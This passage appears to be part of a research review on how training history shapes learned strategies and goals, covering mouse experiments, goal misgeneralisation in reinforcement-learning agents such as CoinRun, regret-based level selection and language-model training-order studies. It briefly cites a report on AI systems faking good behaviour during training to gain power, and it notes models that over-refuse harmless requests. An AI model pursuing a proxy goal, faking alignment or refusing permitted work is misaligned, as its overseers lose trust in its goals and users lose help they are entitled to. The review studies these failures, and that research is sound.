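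The model also reproduces the ten mice that failed to learn, as cases that stay near an early saddle. A version with only one layer of weights did not develop one-sided strategies. Besides depth, these strategies depend on how the units are connected and whether weights can be negative. When the connections for the patterns were complete and the weights could take either sign, all the simulations used both sides.

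In the model, the one-sided strategy is a long plateau, and further training eventually leads to the use of both patterns. If the same is true of mice, early experience determines their strategy for weeks but not permanently. Liebana and colleagues also note that the difficulty of the task on the first day may have encouraged the preferences and the one-sided strategies. If so, shaping might make mice more alike, a possibility the researchers leave for future work.

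Individual learning paths can also differ for reasons other than chance rewards. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, mice on a similar task, again without shaping, also differed in how fast they learned and which side they preferred. The study traces these differences to responses that certain dopamine neurons already had before training. An animal's state before training can thus affect its strategy, just as a network's starting weights can.

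### Separating training from individual differences

The number of animals limits what a comparison between groups can show. Suppose that animals with the same training differ from one another with a standard deviation of σ_a, and that sessions with the same animal differ with a standard deviation of σ_s. With n animals per group and k sessions per animal, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

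√[2(σ_a² + σ_s²/k)/n]

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points both between animals and between sessions from the same animal, two animals per group with 100 sessions each give a standard error of about 10 points for the difference between groups. Ten animals per group with 20 sessions each give 4.6 points, for the same total number of sessions. Recording more sessions or neurons from the same animals reduces only the error from variation within animals, so with two animals per group the standard error would stay near 10 points however long the recordings continued.

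Using more animals does not help if the groups differ in something other than training. Randomly assigning individual animals, rather than whole cages, balances such differences on average. For the maze task, experimenters could train every mouse on the simple version, silence the parietal cortex, and then randomly assign half the mice to the delay task and the other half to more practice on the simple one. Once all the mice had returned to the simple task, silencing the cortex again would show how much its effect had changed in each mouse. Subtracting the average change in the practice group would remove the effects of time and further practice, as well as stable differences between individuals.

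An experimenter could also control the early rewards that otherwise vary by chance. On trials without a pattern, Liebana and colleagues rewarded left and right turns equally often. For the first few days, an experimenter could instead reward only right turns on these trials for a random half of the mice and only left turns for the rest, then train all of them under the original rules. If early rewards matter as the model predicts, more mice in the right-turn group than in the left-turn group should later rely on the right-hand pattern. Handedness and dopamine responses from before training could not explain this difference, because they would on average be the same in both groups.

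## Whether training history decides which goal an agent learns

The animals in these experiments differed in how they solved a task, but they were all working for a reward such as water. Even the mice that kept licking after any long odour still wanted water and had only learned a poor rule for getting it. Two artificial agents, by contrast, can both earn full reward in training while pursuing different outcomes. The difference appears only in a new situation where those outcomes no longer occur together.

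### What counts as a goal representation

A goal representation is an internal variable that steers an agent's behaviour towards an outcome across many situations. Decoding the outcome from the agent's activity is not enough to show that such a variable exists. If a variable represents "go to the cheese", changing it should send the agent somewhere else, from any starting point and by routes it never practised. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Mini and colleagues found circuits for goals inside a maze-solving agent.

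Most researchers infer the goal from behaviour instead. They place the agent in a situation where two possible goals require different actions, and see which goal its actions fit. This identifies a goal that describes the behaviour, but does not locate the internal variable that produces it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the behavioural test into a calculation. For a path τ that an agent takes, they compare

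p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Each R is a possible goal, each d is a fixed way of acting without a goal, and η is how plausible each one is beforehand. One test moved the target in a small grid world. A path straight to the target's old location had a probability of about e^−14 for an agent with a goal and e^−30 for a device without one, so the path counts as goal-directed even though the goal is wrong. When a path got stuck after the starting point changed, a device explained it better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

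### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

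The share of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained this way got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the same network that estimates future reward and guides learning, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no detectable difference to that estimate. An experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

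The random seed alone can change which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others the gem, and most still navigated well. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, so the researchers think some agents learned to detect the line by its green component and others by its red one.

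### Choosing the training levels

Goal misgeneralisation becomes less likely if some training levels separate the two goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make agents seek coins anywhere.

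*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varies how the trainer chooses levels. In one of its three tasks, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning that it earns nearly the same reward in training as the true goal. If the best possible reward is 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. When α is 1 per cent, the average loss is at most 0.01, which gives little training signal to correct the agent.

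The alternative is to select levels by regret:

regret = best possible reward − reward the agent gets

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Replaying the levels with the highest regret therefore gives the agent more levels that distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. If these levels come to make up half of training, the average regret from always going to the corner can rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

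When levels were selected at random, agents in two tasks learned the proxy goal unless at least about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third task, the threshold was about 1 per cent. When levels were selected by regret, agents on the corner task learned to seek the cheese when only 1 per cent of the available levels distinguished the goals. Selection by regret depends on good estimates of regret. In a task with keys and chests, one version did worse than random selection because its estimates of the possible reward were wrong.

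The way a trainer selects levels can thus determine which goal an agent learns. But selection by regret changes the mix of levels as well as their order, so this result doesn't isolate path dependence. To separate the effects of mix and order, an experimenter could record every level that one agent received and give the same levels to a second agent in random order. If the second agent also sought the cheese, the mix would be enough to explain the result. Some of the difference may also come from how quickly the agents learn, since much longer training made random selection slightly more reliable on one task.

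### High and low path dependence

If the final reward does not determine an agent's goal, could a researcher work it out from a record of training? Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, set out two opposing views. They use "path dependence" to mean any sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, including the seed.

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
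|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | may end with different goals | end with much the same goal |
| A check halfway through training | is a good guide to the final goal | may be out of date by the end |
| Early interventions | can have lasting effects | tend to wash out |
| Small differences between laboratories | can matter | matter little |
| How to predict a model's goal | follow what it learns at each stage | ask which solution the data and the learning method favour |

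On the first view, early solutions persist and reduce the pressure to learn others. Checking a model halfway through training is then valuable, but a second training run may provide little evidence about the first model's goal. On the second view, later training can replace early solutions, which makes the halfway check less useful and a second run more useful.

Hebbar and Hubinger did not take a side, and they warned that these properties might not occur together. Results from the maze agents suggest that they don't always. The variation between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found fits high path dependence. But *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent on a simplified version of the cheese task that would have counted as misaligned if training had stopped at an early checkpoint. A check at that point would have been a poor guide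 to the final policy, as the low path dependence view predicts.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) offers theoretical support for predicting the outcome from the data. It draws on a theory of statistical learning in which the data distribution determines which solution a model learns, and the model can sometimes learn a simpler solution instead of a more accurate one. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that small language models went through the same broad phases of learning in all four orders of training data, but spent different amounts of time in each. The study fitted one set of phases to all the orders together, which makes shared phases easier to find, and it did not measure goals.

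In a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith notes that arguments about the training path may turn out to be irrelevant. They would be if gradient descent in effect compared the possible kinds of model directly and favoured one of them, regardless of what came earlier in training. A reader commenting on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggests more modestly that some training procedures are highly path-dependent and others are not. The evidence fits this view better than it fits a single answer for all of machine learning.

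### Maze agents with two goals in sequence

Brown and Young's experiment comes closest to a direct test. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal object. Another 96 trained for 3 million steps on one object and then 3 million more on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

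Each agent's choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of pairs left out of the calculation, excluding near-ties. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.

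To explain the pattern, Brown and Young built a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In a simplified version, all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn. Training on an object with value v then adds the same amount to its colour and its shape,

(T − v)/2

so that the object reaches a target value T. With T = 4, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross is now already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross.

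| Order of goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the probability of choosing one object over another is 1/(1 + e^−D), where D is the difference in value, the first agent chooses a blue diamond over a blue cross 73 per cent of the time and the second only 27 per cent. With a blue diamond and a red cross as the two goals, all four features end at 2 in either order. Similarly, reversing the order of the goals could change the real agents' preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not.

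The old preferences survive in this model because nothing in the second stage penalizes them. An agent that sees only red crosses loses no reward by also valuing diamonds. The unused parts of the weights in Ger and Barak's networks persist for a similar reason.

Brown and Young also measured how much order mattered overall, using a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Their full model predicted the agents' choices with an error of 0.151. The error was 0.153 for a version given both goals but not their order, 0.204 for one given only the last goal, and 0.368 for random guessing. Earlier training clearly mattered, but including the order improved predictions only slightly on average. This average may understate the effect of order, since it includes agents with only one goal and pairs of goals with no shared feature.

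Each agent had a single seed, so individual examples are less reliable than the averages. Reversing the goals also changes the last stage of training, unlike in the experiments that reverse two tasks and then add identical training. The agents are feedforward networks that see the whole maze at once, whereas a recurrent network on a laboratory task has to carry information through time. Brown and Young fitted the values in the model to the agents' choices rather than reading them from the agents' activity, so they measured preferences but did not identify a goal representation.

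### Reordered training in language models

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closer to the design with a common last stage. They took a partly trained language model with about a billion weights and trained copies of it on two collections of text in opposite orders. One collection was filtered web text, and the other, the safety text, contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All copies then went through the same two stages. The first taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The second taught them to prefer better answers over worse ones, which made them refuse less often. The table gives the size of this drop in refusals, averaged over three seeds.

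| Set of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
| XSTest | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |

The order of earlier training therefore affected how the models responded to identical later training. But the text closest to that later training had the greater effect, which is evidence more for recency than for a lasting influence of the text seen first. In a related comparison, ending with safety text instead of ordinary web text kept refusal 9.1 points higher when the final text equalled about 1 per cent of the preceding training, but only about 0.5 points higher when it equalled 0.01 per cent.

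Refusing requests is also different from having a goal. Lu and colleagues measured refusal by counting stock phrases such as "I cannot", and models whose training ended with safety text refused harmless requests more often as well. When the answers were scored for harmfulness with a separate classifier, there was at most a weak difference. The models may have kept a habit of refusing without any aim of preventing harm.

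Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured something closer to values. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights to answer survey questions as most Democrats or most Republicans do, then trained it further on different mixes of the two kinds of answer. For models that favoured Democratic answers after both stages, the table gives the share of those answers that switched to the Republican one when the researchers intervened.

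| Preference after the first stage | Told to give the Republican answer | Last stage's weight changes scaled down |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

Models with similar final answers differed in how easily those answers changed. The second intervention partly undoes the last stage, so it is not surprising that it brings back an earlier Republican preference. The groups also had different mixes of opinions in the last stage, and the label "Democratic" covers opinions of varying strength, so earlier training may not explain all the difference. Choosing a party's survey answers is also weaker evidence of a goal than seeking an object across hundreds of new situations.

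### From a different representation to a different goal

Experiments have shown that earlier training can change a network's task representation. Brown and Young's experiment shows that earlier training can also change which outcomes a maze agent seeks, at least in a small feedforward network. None of these experiments traced a change in goal to a change in representation, so the link between the two is an inference.

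Differences in internal activity may not reveal whether agents have different goals. Flip-flop networks that store a pulse in different ways can still produce the same output, and a small change in how an agent's activity controls its actions could send it to a different object while leaving most of that activity the same. To demonstrate the link, researchers would need two agents that earn the same reward in training but seek different outcomes because of their histories. They would then have to find the internal variable that differs, copy its value from one agent to the other, and show that the second agent now seeks what the first one did.
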